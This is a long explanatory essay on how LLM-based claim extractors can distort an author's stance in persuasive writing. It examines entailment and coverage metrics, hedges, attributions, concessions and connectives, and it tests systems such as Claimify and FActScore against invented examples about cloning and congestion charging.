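# Do Language Models Shift an Author's Stance When They Extract Claims from Persuasive Texts?

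## Claim extraction and the parts of an author's stance

Claim extraction turns a text into a list of short statements that each make sense on their own. Researchers now usually do this with a large language model, and the extractor is the model together with its prompt. People use the lists to check the facts in a chatbot's answer, map the reasoning of an essay, or sort large numbers of public comments. When the source is meant to persuade, it also matters whether the list still conveys what the author was arguing.

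A single sentence is enough to show the problem. Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, wrote a sample essay on cloning whose conclusion runs roughly as follows: although cloning carries some risks, such as military misuse, I strongly believe that it benefits humanity. An extractor might return two claims:

- Cloning carries some risks, such as military misuse.
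- Cloning benefits humanity.

Neither claim misquotes the writer, but someone who saw only the list could not tell which of the two the writer was arguing for, and might think the writer was undecided. An author's stance is which side the author takes on a proposition and how strongly. A stance shift is any difference between that stance and the one the extracted claims convey.

### Two lines of work

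Claim extraction has two ancestors, and they want different things from a text. One is automated fact-checking. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out to grade biographies written by language models. A single verdict on a whole biography was too crude, and so was a verdict on each sentence, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Their method breaks the biography into "atomic facts", checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports:

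score = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts

ChatGPT scored 58%. Two of the assumptions that Min and colleagues state for the formula are that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given fact and that every fact counts equally. An opinion article breaks both. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they are not subjective or debatable.

Later extractors in this line often filter out opinion on purpose. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, which discards sentences with nothing verifiable in them and trims mixed sentences to their verifiable part. The prompt in *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do financial work, excludes predictions, opinions and recommendations. This filtering is sensible for checking facts, but on an essay it could delete the thesis and keep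 the supporting statistics.

Argument mining, the other ancestor of claim extraction, looks for the thesis first. Stab and Gurevych annotated 402 student essays by hand, marking the major claim (the author's standpoint on the topic), the claims for or against it, and the premises (the reasons offered for or against a claim). The result is a tree that shows each statement's role in the argument. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds such a structure with a language model. The system finds the components, can merge those that belong together (a conditional and its consequence, for instance), rewrites each to stand alone, picks out the main conclusion and links the rest to it. The links can also record an undercut, which attacks an inference rather than a premise. For example, "The sprinkler ran overnight" undercuts the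 inference from a wet lawn to rain without disputing that the lawn is wet. Much of the author's stance is in these links, which a flat list of claims leaves out.

The two traditions define "claim" differently, and argument mining has no settled definition of its own. Daxenberger, Eger and colleagues (2017), in *What is the Essence of a Claim?*, compared six argument mining datasets and found that each used a rather different definition of what annotators should mark.

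### Atomic claims and standing alone

An atomic claim is an extracted statement meant to make only one assertion. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, give the example of a deliberately false sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic, which yields four atomic claims, one for each thing it asserts about him. They take their principle from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, which holds that an atomic fact is a property of an individual or a relation between individuals.

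Atomicity is harder to apply. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim per state, but it could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and finally "California exists." They leave atomicity out of their evaluation for that reason. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, call the definition contentious. Their own definition requires an atomic claim to be verifiable, which rules out subjective opinion. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that fully atomic facts are the wrong unit and that a claim should carry just enough context to be unambiguous.

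When Wanner and colleagues ran several splitting methods over the same machine-written biographies, the average number of subclaims that the original text supported ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 per biography, depending on the method. Some projects deliberately vary how finely they split different kinds of text. The rules in *MedSNIP* (2026), a medical fact-checking benchmark, split consumer health advice finely but keep a clinical case at about one claim per sentence.

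Where an extraction system puts the qualifiers matters most for stance. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating France's population as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. One existing system extracts the claim that France has 64.5 million people and puts the date and the exclusion into separate claims. Another keeps everything in one sentence. TriQua's own system stores a core claim with the qualifiers attached as labelled fields. If the sentence were instead a policy proposal with the qualifier "only if Parliament approves", the first system would list the proposal as an unconditional claim.

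Splitting creates a need for decontextualization, which means rewriting a claim so that it keeps its meaning outside its original passage. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard definition, which requires that a reader can interpret the new sentence with no context and that it has the same truth-conditional meaning (roughly, is true in the same circumstances) as the old one had in its original context. For example, "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" is rewritten to name the Croatia national football team and the World Cup.

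The definition deliberately excludes implicature, which is what a sentence suggests without stating. Someone who answers "Has Croatia ever won?" with that sentence about the final is implying no, and a valid rewrite may lose that implication. The procedure also lets annotators delete discourse markers such as "therefore" that make sense only in context. Encyclopedia text loses little meaning this way, but in an essay a discourse marker such as "admittedly" may be the only sign that the author is conceding a point.

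One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A source should entail the claims extracted from it. Coverage is the share of the source's relevant content that appears in the extracted claims. What counts as relevant depends on the purpose. Metropolitansky and Larson count only verifiable information, so their measure excludes an author's values.

### What can change in a stance

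A stance has several parts, and an extractor can alter one while leaving the others alone. The invented examples below stay with cloning.

| Part of the stance | The author writes | The extracted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Side | Parliament should not ban cloning. | Parliament should ban cloning. |
| Intensity | Cloning is indispensable to medicine. | Cloning is useful to medicine. |
| Certainty | Cloning will probably shorten the wait for organs. | Cloning will shorten the wait for organs. |
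| Scope | Cloning helps patients who need a transplant. | Cloning helps patients. |
| Caveats | Cloning should be legal if a regulator approves each use. | Cloning should be legal. |
| Attribution | Critics say that cloning degrades human life. | Cloning degrades human life. |
| Relative weight | Military misuse is a minor worry beside the lives cloning will save. | Cloning could lead to military misuse. Cloning will save lives. |

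Intensity and certainty are easy to confuse. Intensity is how strongly the author favours or opposes something, and certainty is how sure the author is that a statement is true. A writer who is quite sure that a measure would do a little good expresses high certainty but low intensity. Hedges, such as "may" or "probably", lower the author's commitment to a claim. Certainty inflation occurs when a rewrite expresses more confidence than the source.

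Scope is the range of people, places or cases to which a claim is said to apply. An extracted claim can lose its scope and still look complete. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of John Smith, who supports government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. The sentence "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense on its own, but Smith may oppose regulation of AI or healthcare. A caveat is a stated condition, exception or concession that limits a claim. Attribution marks who holds the claim.

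Unlike the other entries in the table, relative weight is a property of the whole list of claims. Each claim in the last row may be accurate, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time may find nothing to correct.

### Asserting, reporting and conceding

Political writers often discuss claims they do not believe. *Examining Political Rhetoric with Epistemic Stance Detection* (Gupta, Blodgett and colleagues, 2022) studies this in 370 American political books published between 1993 and 2020. Epistemic stance is the part of stance that concerns what someone holds to be true and how firmly, not what they approve or disapprove of. The paper's scheme, taken from an annotated news corpus called FactBank, labels each pairing of a source (the author or anyone mentioned) with an event. The label records whether the source affirms or denies the event, and whether they treat it as certain, probable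 or possible. A further label, "uncommitted", covers a source who takes no position.

In one of their examples, simplified from a book in the collection, the author reports a hint in *Congressional Quarterly* that Mitch McConnell said Barack Obama had paid no attention to Republican ideas. McConnell is certain that Obama did not listen. The magazine treats it as probable that McConnell made the remark, and takes no position on whether the remark was true. The author asserts only that the magazine hinted at it. An extractor that returned "Obama did not listen to Republican ideas" would attribute McConnell's certainty to the author, despite the two layers of reporting between them.

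Political authors often cite their opponents' beliefs in order to argue against them. Gupta and colleagues listed the twenty people or groups whose beliefs left-wing authors cite most disproportionately, and did the same for right-wing authors. They coded four entries on the left's list and seven on the right's as opponents.

The labels are hard for both software and people to tell apart. On news text, the researchers' classifier, a small model by present standards, scored 90.7 out of 100 at recognising events a source affirms as certain, but only 62.7 for "possible" and 51.4 for "probable". When the researchers tried using crowd workers to label new examples, the workers' labels differed greatly from those of FactBank's trained experts.

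Deleting an attribution does not always change the stance, however. *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation* (Jo, Visser and colleagues, 2020) discusses a speaker who argues for veganism by saying that environmental scientists proved vegan diets cut meat production by 73%. The speaker asserts the figure and cites the scientists as support. Removing the mention of the scientists weakens the support for the claim but does not change the speaker's stance, whereas removing "critics say" can reverse an author's stance. Both phrases introduce reported speech, and an extractor can tell only from the surrounding argument whether the author endorses the reported claim.

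A concession is different again, because the author does assert it. In the cloning essay, the author grants that misuse is possible. An epistemic label would correctly attribute that possibility to the author but wouldn't show that it counts against the thesis. Stab and Gurevych's "for" and "against" labels do show this, and 278 of the 1,506 claims in their corpus (about 18%) were "against". Human annotators had trouble with the smaller concessions too, and often failed to mark an opening "although" clause as a separate point against the claim that followed.

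### Why persuasive texts are harder

Choi and colleagues built their dataset from Wikipedia after a pilot study showed that encyclopedic text was substantially easier to decontextualize than newswire or literary text. Persuasive writing adds other difficulties, starting with the thesis. The annotation guide in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), a study of persuasion judgments, separates propositions of fact ("Self-driving cars are safer than human drivers") from those of value ("The death penalty is morally unacceptable") and those of policy, which concern what people should do. Daxenberger and colleagues read a sample of claims from the student essays and found that most were about value or policy, which fact-checking extractors are instructed to skip.

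The order of arguments also conveys an author's stance. Essay-writing guides recommend putting opposing arguments in the second-to-last paragraph, and the cloning essay does so. Its paragraph on military misuse opens with "Admittedly", but the next sentence, about manipulating genes to create obedient soldiers, has no such marker. Extracted on its own, that sentence reads as if its author wants cloning banned.

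Authors also leave some claims for the reader to infer. An author who asks "Don't vegan diets lack essential nutrients, though?" is asserting that they do. Jo and colleagues wrote 94 rules for turning questions in political debates into the statements behind them, but found that "Would you ...?" can mean that you would or that you would not, depending on context, so a wrong guess reverses the author's position. Daxenberger and colleagues found that rhetorical questions and sarcasm were common in online arguments about education, and that 10% to 35% of claims there were hedged, depending on the topic. The system by Pirozelli and colleagues can fill in unstated premises, which may clarify the reasoning, but the author never wrote the added sentences and might not accept them.

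### Faithfulness and truth

An extracted claim can match what the author said and still be false. If an essay argues that genetically modified food harms human health, a faithful extractor reports that claim as strongly as the essay does, however poor the evidence. Softening it to "some people worry about genetically modified food" might make the list of claims more accurate about food, but it would misrepresent the essay. Wanner and colleagues have the splitter report what the text claims and leave judging those claims to a later step. Extractor prompts now often include similar instructions. The MedSNIP prompt, for example, instructs the model to preserve the response's stance and not to correct claims that look wrong.

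"Factuality" can mean truth about the world, agreement with a source text, or an author's degree of commitment, so Gupta and colleagues avoid the word. The two standards also differ in how researchers judge missing context. Metropolitansky and Larson count an omission as a fault only if restoring the context would affect the fact-checker's result, either the verdict or, where the reasoning matters, the evidence behind it. This test works for the example of John Smith and his regulations, but not for "The death penalty is morally unacceptable", because an extractor could drop "in almost every case" and the fact-checker would have no verdict to change.

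## Which shifts follow from splitting a text into claims

Logic settles part of the question before anyone runs a model. The usual standard for an extracted claim is that the source entails it. Imagine a perfect checker that applies this standard to each claim in a list. Some stance shifts would always fail the check, and others would always pass. This invented paragraph will serve as the test case:

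> Congestion charging probably cuts city traffic, at least where buses are good. Critics say it hurts the poor, and in some cities it may. But on balance large cities should try it, provided the revenue goes to transport.

The author is in favour, with reservations. Seven words and phrases qualify the paragraph's assertions: "probably", "at least where buses are good", "critics say", "in some cities", "may", "on balance" and "provided the revenue goes to transport".

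### Strengthening fails, softening passes

The standard account of words like "may" uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. As *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) summarises it, "it must be raining" is true if it is raining in every world that the available information leaves open, and "it might be raining" is true if it is raining in at least one of them. That world need not be the actual one, so "may p" does not entail "p". But anyone who accepts that charging cuts traffic has to accept that it probably does, and that it may.

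An entailment check therefore rejects claims that overstate the author's certainty but accepts claims that understate it. "Congestion charging cuts city traffic" fails against the invented paragraph, but if the author had written that flatly, "Congestion charging may cut city traffic" would pass. The check also rejects changing "useful" to "indispensable" but accepts the reverse, since anything indispensable is useful. Removing "critics say" fails because the critics could be wrong, and reversing the author's side fails too.

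The check catches changes in scope less reliably. Dropping "where buses are good" widens the claim about traffic, and the wider claim fails the check. Dropping "in some cities" from "in some cities it may hurt the poor" leaves "it may hurt the poor", which passes because the longer sentence implies it. Most readers would still take the shorter sentence to be about cities in general.

Softened claims mislead because listeners expect a speaker to give the most precise information available, as the philosopher of language Paul Grice described in the 1960s. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), someone who knows that John is in the pub says that he is in the pub or the library. The answer is true, but the listener wrongly concludes that the speaker doesn't know which. Likewise, a reader who finds "may cut traffic" in a list of extracted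 claims will conclude that the author was unsure.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists softening among the ways language models alter a source when they summarize it, such as by changing "confirmed" to "claims" or "alleges". Replacing the entailment check with a similarity measure wouldn't help much, since *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that similarity scores stayed high while certainty shifted. Running the entailment check in both directions would catch softening in a sentence-for-sentence paraphrase, but it doesn't work for splitting, because a claim taken from a longer sentence almost never entails the whole sentence.

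Splitting can also separate possibilities that the author put together. Holliday and colleagues list the inference from "might p" and "might q" to "might p and q" as invalid. Suppose an author writes that charging may cut traffic without hurting the poor. An extractor could return "Charging may cut traffic" and "Charging may leave the poor unharmed". The source entails both claims, but someone could accept both and still think that every charge that cuts traffic hurts the poor, which is the view the author was rejecting.

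An entailment check also does not catch omission, because a source that entails four claims entails any three of them. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) notes that misinformation researchers treat omission as a form of deception in its own right. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) has a category, which an entailment check lacks, for summary sentences whose meaning changes because crucial context is missing.

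Real checkers make mistakes. All twenty-nine language models that Holliday and colleagues tested made some basic errors with "if", "might" or "must". Newer models have long since replaced them. The gaps described here would remain even if a checker never made a mistake.

### Splitting at "but", "because" and "if"

When a sentence joins two statements, the joining word determines whether the source entails each one. The table gives the possible combinations. The columns for "but" and "because" follow *Truth-Functors*, a University of Oxford logic tutorial, with "but" treated as equivalent to "and". The column for "if" follows the *Indicative Conditionals* entry.

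| A | B | A but B | A because B | A if B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | depends on the link | can be true |
| true | false | false | false | can be true |
| false | true | false | false | false |
| false | false | false | false | can be true |

"A but B" and "A because B" are true only when both parts are true, so each entails both A and B. "A if B" can be true when both parts are false, so it entails neither.

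Splitting "A but B" produces two claims that are each accurate to the text, but it loses how the author weighed one against the other. An experiment in *'But' Implicatures* (Janssens and Schaeken, 2016) happens to make a similar split. It gave 210 students in Belgium short stories, in Dutch, about someone making a decision. In one, a mother is deciding whether her daughter can have a teddy bear and thinks, "Ella has been bad, but she lost her teddy bear." Another version replaces "but" with a full stop. The students then chose what the mother would conclude. When the conclusion began with "so", 64% of answers followed the second argument if "but" joined the two, compared with 56% if a full stop separated them.

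Eight percentage points is a modest effect, and the strength of the arguments mattered much more. Across both versions, 82% of the "so" conclusions followed the second argument when it was strong and the first was weak, but only 35% did in the reverse case. So readers weigh bare claims against each other mostly by how strong the claims look to them. That is bad for an author who raises an alarming objection to dismiss it. However, the arguments were about everyday decisions, and nobody has shown that the same percentages hold for policy essays.

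Keeping the word "but" doesn't always preserve the author's stance, because the order of the clauses also matters. "Charging is unpopular, but it works" favours charging, while "Charging works, but it is unpopular" leans against it. On Grice's view, the contrast in "but" is a conventional implicature, meaning that the word conveys it without affecting whether the sentence is true. A strict entailment check would then accept either sentence as a paraphrase of the other. Some philosophers doubt that such words have no effect on truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kent Bach's objection that calling Jill English and therefore brave says more than calling her English and brave. If the same is true of "but", a checker could reject the swapped sentence. It still could not reject splitting the sentence into two claims, because the split only removes content.

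**Because.** Here the lost content is the link. Schnieder (2011), in *A Logic for ‘Because’*, compares "JFK died because he was shot" with "JFK died because Chernobyl exploded." All the parts are true, but only the sentence about the shooting is. In an argument, the link can decide the author's side. Take an opponent of charging who writes: "Traffic fell after the city began charging, but it fell because petrol prices doubled." Split into claims, this becomes:

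- The city began charging.
- Traffic fell afterwards.
- Petrol prices doubled.

The source entails all three, and a reader could easily take them as evidence that charging works.

Schnieder also separates the "because" that explains a fact from the "because" that gives a reason for believing it. In "The charge must be working, because the buses run on time", the author uses the punctual buses as evidence that the charge is working. If either fact explains the other, the charge explains why the buses are punctual. Splitting the sentence into one claim about the charge and one about the buses removes the "because", and the two claims are then compatible with either reading.

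An extractor can avoid losing the link by stating it as a separate claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a biomedical statement that a gene variant raises two disease markers, "causing" certain neurons to degenerate. The checker wrongly marked the whole statement as supported, but correctly rejected the causal part once it was a separate claim. Splitting made the error easier to find because it kept the causal verb.

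**If.** Of the three splits, an entailment check catches only the split of "A if B" into "A" and "B". The *Indicative Conditionals* entry gives "provided that" as an adequate synonym for "if", and uses the example "If it's a square, it has four sides", which is true of an unseen figure even if the figure is a triangle. The invented paragraph therefore entails neither "Large cities should try congestion charging" nor "The revenue goes to transport". Philosophers still disagree about what makes a conditional true, but the competing accounts in the entry all allow a true conditional to have two false parts.

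The check can also be too strict about conditions. Many readers would take "provided the revenue goes to transport" to mean that the author opposes charging if the money goes elsewhere. Holliday and colleagues class that inference as invalid, because "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was" does not entail that if Mary stayed away, Sue did too. A claim stating the author's opposition would therefore fail the check, even though the author might well agree with it.

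Some systems record these links when they split a text. *TRUST Agents* (2026) keeps a logical formula and a list of causal links alongside the claims, although a formula built from "and", "or" and "if" has no symbol for "but". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts the model to identify attributions, conditions and concessions before splitting the text.

### Three extractions of one paragraph

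An extractor that strips all seven qualifiers from the congestion-charging paragraph returns this:

- Congestion charging cuts city traffic.
- Congestion charging hurts the poor.
- Large cities should try congestion charging.

One that keeps them returns this:

- Congestion charging probably cuts city traffic, at least where buses are good.
- Critics say congestion charging hurts the poor.
- In some cities, congestion charging may hurt the poor.
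- On balance, large cities should try congestion charging, provided the revenue goes to transport.

A third extractor returns a single claim:

- Critics say congestion charging hurts the poor.

The coverage scores below are based on the paragraph's four statements, as given in the full list. A statement counts as covered if it appears in any form, even without its qualifiers. By this standard, the three stripped claims cover all four statements, because the critics' charge and the author's own concession become the same sentence once their qualifiers are removed.

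| | Stripped list | Full list | Critics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the source entails | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Statements covered | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Qualifiers kept | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Side a reader would infer | in favour | in favour, with reservations | against |

The stripped list fails the entailment check completely. It overstates the author's confidence, drops the condition and presents the critics' accusation as the author's own belief, but a reader would still know that the author wants large cities to try charging. The critics-only list has a perfect entailment score, so anyone choosing between the two on entailment alone would pick it, even though it suggests that the author takes the opposite side.

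The critics-only list scores low on coverage because it captures only a quarter of the paragraph. But coverage treats every statement as equally important. If an extractor drops the recommendation from the full list, the source still entails all three remaining claims and coverage is three out of four, yet the author now appears undecided. If the extractor drops the critics' charge instead, both scores are the same and the stance is almost intact. Counting qualifiers also does little to separate these two lists. The first keeps five of the seven and the second keeps six, even though only the first loses the author's conclusion.

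A coverage measure built for fact-checking, like the one Metropolitansky and Larson use, would do even worse. It ignores recommendations, so a list that omits "large cities should try it" could still get a perfect score.

### Stance belongs to the whole list

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, describe the rule that most evaluations of faithfulness assume. A text is faithful only if the source supports every unit in it, so the text's score is the lowest score of any unit:

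score of list = min(score of claim 1, ..., score of claim n)

Removing a claim can never lower this minimum, so every selection from a list that passes will also pass. All 15 non-empty selections from the full list of four claims get a perfect score. Seven of them leave out the recommendation, and three of those contain only points against charging. An extractor can also raise its score by dropping the claims that are hardest to state accurately, which in a persuasive text may well be the qualified ones.

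Averaging the claims' scores would not help, because the average of perfect scores is perfect. It would also weaken the check on strengthening, since one inflated claim among ten accurate ones barely changes the average. Zhang and colleagues found signs that human annotators do something similar. On two of four benchmarks, annotators' verdicts on whole summaries consistently tracked the average of the sentence scores more closely than the minimum. The evidence on the other two was mixed.

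Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether automatic checks miss a misleading text when its individual parts are accurate. They took summaries of novels and television episodes, had a model break each into events, shuffled the events, and had the model retell the story in the new order. In one original summary, Mike's violence comes before the breakup and Amy's outing with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so that Amy seems to have provoked him, even though no single event is false.

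The researchers then measured how well different methods told accurate summaries from altered ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FActScore, the method of Min and colleagues that checks each atomic fact separately, scored 50.45. The same model (GPT-4o mini) scored 64.23 when it judged the whole text at once. Current models would probably do better at judging the whole text, but they would not improve the fact-by-fact method in the same way, because a better checker would only confirm more reliably that each fact is true. The benchmark uses stories and changes their order, so it doesn't measure how often extractors distort arguments, but it shows the same weakness in checking claims one at a time.

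Arguments add a difficulty that stories don't have. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) contrast strict inference with defeasible inference, in which new information makes a conclusion more or less likely without proving or refuting it. In strict inference, a text that entails a statement must also entail every atomic part of it. The researchers found no such rule for defeasible inference, because the result depends on how much each piece of evidence counts. For example, learning that a man wears a city uniform makes it more likely that he is a garbage man sweeping up a spill, but has no bearing on whether there is a can nearby.

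"On balance" expresses a defeasible judgment. Two writers could agree on the first three claims in the full list and still disagree about whether large cities should try charging. The claims about traffic and the poor don't determine the author's position, and the recommendation alone leaves out what the author conceded. Checking each claim separately can catch a missing "probably" or condition, but judging whether the list still conveys the author's stance requires considering all the claims together, including those left out.

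### Can readers restore the context?

One defense of claim lists is that readers can still check the source to see what the author meant. For some gaps this is a good answer. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss the claim that "the court" helped secure George W. Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. The claim doesn't name the court, but the gap is obvious, and only the US Supreme Court fits.

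The reply is much weaker when a claim looks complete. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that in their John Smith example, someone noticed the missing context only after trying to check the claim. They also give the example "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence that calls Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. Someone reading only the claim would think Miller designs buildings and see no reason to look further. "Critics say congestion charging hurts the poor" looks just as complete, and gives no sign that the author went on to recommend charging.

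Readers who don't go back to the source may also fill in what is missing themselves. The teddy bear experiment suggests that they follow whichever argument seems stronger to them. Software that sorts or counts the claims may never process the source.

An extractor could instead build the context into each claim. Gunjal and Durrett describe a drawback of this for fact-checking: the evidence has to confirm every added detail. In their synthetic test, an average of 6% of claims gained extra information that could make a checker reject a claim whose main point was sound. To preserve stance, the added context would have to include the author's reasoning. The claim "Although critics say congestion charging hurts the poor, and in some cities it may, large cities should on balance try it, provided the revenue goes to transport" preserves nearly everything the author meant, but it repeats most of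 the original paragraph.

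## What tests of claim extractors measure and leave out

Most tests of claim extractors come from fact-checking, so they grade claims on how useful they are to a fact-checker. Metropolitansky and Larson built the most detailed test alongside their own extractor, Claimify, and found that the source entails 99% of Claimify's claims. That figure depends heavily on what Claimify discards first, which matters to anyone who wants to run it on essays.

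### How Claimify works

Claimify takes a question and a chatbot's answer and works through the answer one sentence at a time. Each sentence goes through up to three stages, each with its own prompt.

Claimify's selection stage discards or trims whatever is unverifiable. The model checks each sentence three times, and the sentence goes no further unless the model finds something verifiable at least twice. One chatbot answer contained the sentence "This could revolutionize transplantation, wound healing, organ function and lifespan." Claimify discarded it, reasoning that "could" signals speculation. Another answer said that human activities threaten certain organisms, which may not survive much longer without conservation efforts. Claimify kept the part about threats and cut the warning about survival, which would probably be the main point of an essay about conservation.

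In the next stage, disambiguation, the model looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. It resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers with the same context would probably agree on the meaning. Otherwise Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any part that is clear.

Some of these ambiguities are about attribution. One answer cited CNN for the view that solar power is among the best potential solutions to the climate crisis, and added that it could dominate the US grid in as little as ten years. Claimify dropped the sentence because the forecast could have been either CNN's or the writer's. This is careful, since a wrong guess would credit the forecast to someone who never made it. But the prompt gives the same treatment to a sentence that begins "Sustainable manufacturing, as emphasized by John Smith and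 Jane Doe, is critical". Essayists often cite allies this way, and dropping such sentences would remove claims the author was making with the experts' support.

The last stage, decomposition, splits what remains into standalone claims and puts any inferred context in brackets. Its prompt requires claims to keep attributions. For example, if a sentence reports that John highlights the importance of transparent communication, the claim must include that John highlights it.

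### What the 99% covers

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three annotators labelled the 6,490 sentences in these answers by whether each contained a factual claim, and about 63% of the sentences in the final sample did. Claimify and the extractors it was compared with all ran on GPT-4o, which also did the grading. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o.

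The three measures are entailment, coverage and decontextualization. For entailment, GPT-4o judges whether the source sentence, read in context, entails each claim. For coverage, GPT-4o breaks each sentence into separate pieces of information, labels each one verifiable or unverifiable, and checks which of them appear in the claims. For decontextualization, GPT-4o writes a second version of each claim with as much context as the source allows, and a search engine gathers evidence for both versions. The original claim fails only if the missing context affects the fact-checker's result.

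On decontextualization the extractors were close, with about 81% of Claimify's claims passing and 78% to 79% of the others'. They differed more on the other two measures:

| Extractor | Claims the source entails | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.2% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 3.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 73.8% |
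| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 80.5% |

The last column is 100% minus the specificity that Metropolitansky and Larson report. Specificity is the share of unverifiable elements that an extractor correctly left out of its claims.

The 99% figure partly reflects whether claims keep their attribution. The judge's instructions state that "John highlights that X" does not entail X, so a claim that drops John should fail. But when Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims by hand, they disagreed with the judge on five, including three it had wrongly passed.

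The figure is much less informative about hedges. A claim that loses its hedge should fail the entailment check, but the selection stage is meant to remove speculative sentences first, and the check doesn't cover the ones it removes. The results also don't show separately how often the remaining hedges were preserved.

### Keeping an opinion counts as an error

The coverage measure penalises an extractor for reporting opinions. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate this with a sentence about the "iconic" American flag and its 50 stars and 13 stripes. A good list gives the stars and the stripes. A list that says the flag is iconic loses marks, because no evidence could settle that. In full, the accuracy score is:

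accuracy = (verifiable elements covered + unverifiable elements left out) ÷ all elements

The congestion-charging paragraph from the previous section shows how this affects an argument. Of its four statements, the critics' accusation is verifiable, since anyone can look up what critics say. The recommendation to try charging is an opinion, and the remark that charging may hurt the poor in some cities is speculation. The statement that charging probably cuts traffic could be labeled verifiable or unverifiable. The table scores two of the earlier lists, one with only the critics' accusation and one with all four statements and their qualifiers.

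| Label on the traffic statement | Critics-only list | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Verifiable | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The critics-only list wins both times, although it suggests that the author opposes charging.

Claimify's coverage accuracy was 87.9% and SAFE's was 74.6%, but that ranking could reverse on essays. The two covered almost the same share of verifiable elements, so nearly all of the gap comes from the unverifiable content that SAFE kept. Some of that content will have been filler, but in an opinion article it would include the opinion. These results don't show that SAFE is a good extractor for essays, because nobody checked whether the opinions it kept were as strong or as qualified as in the source.

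### What the prompts discard

Claimify's selection prompt gives the model examples of sentences with nothing to check, such as "Technological progress should be inclusive" and "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare." It also shows how to trim a sentence that mixes checkable and uncheckable content. A sentence that calls Smith's advocacy for renewable energy crucial becomes "Smith advocates for renewable energy," which removes the writer's endorsement but keeps Smith's opinion.

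*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* trains a small model (Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters) to extract claims, using a prompt that lists what to leave out. Several items on that list describe the parts of an essay where the author's stance is clearest. The examples on the right are invented.

| The prompt excludes | In an essay, this could be |
|---|---|
| Generic or normative opinions | Large cities should try congestion charging. |
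| Unattributed speculation | Charging would probably shorten bus journeys. |
| Pure conclusions and summaries | On balance, the case for charging is strong. |
| Instructions and suggestions | Ask your council to run a trial. |

The same prompt tells the model to keep attributed statements, even speculative ones, because whether someone made them can be checked. Claimify's prompt does the same, and leaves unchanged a sentence about how some economists expect a regulation to affect production costs. Both systems therefore keep opinions attributed to other people but remove the author's own. Under a strict reading of the exclusion list, the only claim that survives from the congestion-charging paragraph is "Critics say congestion charging hurts the poor." A more lenient reading also keeps the claim about traffic, but neither reading keeps the recommendation.

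That exercise applies the rules by hand, and a real model might apply them less consistently. But a more capable model might not be better for the author, because it would probably be more reliable at following the instruction to discard opinions.

Training pushes the *Distill and Align* model further in this direction. Part of its reward comes from a checklist that another language model fills in for each claim. A claim that isn't a single verifiable proposition scores zero. A verifiable claim gets a weighted score:

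- 0.40 if a reader could find the right evidence from the claim alone
- 0.30 if it names people and things explicitly
- 0.15 if it keeps the qualifiers it needs
- 0.15 if it adds nothing

The checklist reward penalizes a model far more for reporting the author's opinion than for dropping the author's caveat. A claim that loses a necessary qualifier but is otherwise fine still scores 0.85. An opinion scores zero, and this reduces the reward for the whole output to zero because the reward is the geometric mean of the claims' scores (the nth root of the product of n scores).

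The checklist's examples of qualifiers are time, attribution, conditions, scope and location. The prompt also lists what the model must preserve when it splits a sentence, including negations and attributions. Neither list includes words that show how certain a claim is. In the human evaluation, three annotators rated claims from 25 chatbot responses for being verifiable, coherent, clear, complete and free of repetition, but they didn't check specifically for these words.

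### Reporting verbs are not hedges

*CREDENCE* looks more promising for persuasive text because its prompt doesn't tell the model to leave out opinions, so a thesis should at least appear among the extracted claims. However, the prompt tells the model to split both "A but B" and "A because B" into A and B. The first split loses how the author weighed A against B, and the second loses the author's reasoning. The prompt also tells the model to keep "the same modality/reporting verb" and never to rewrite a reported intention as an event that happened.

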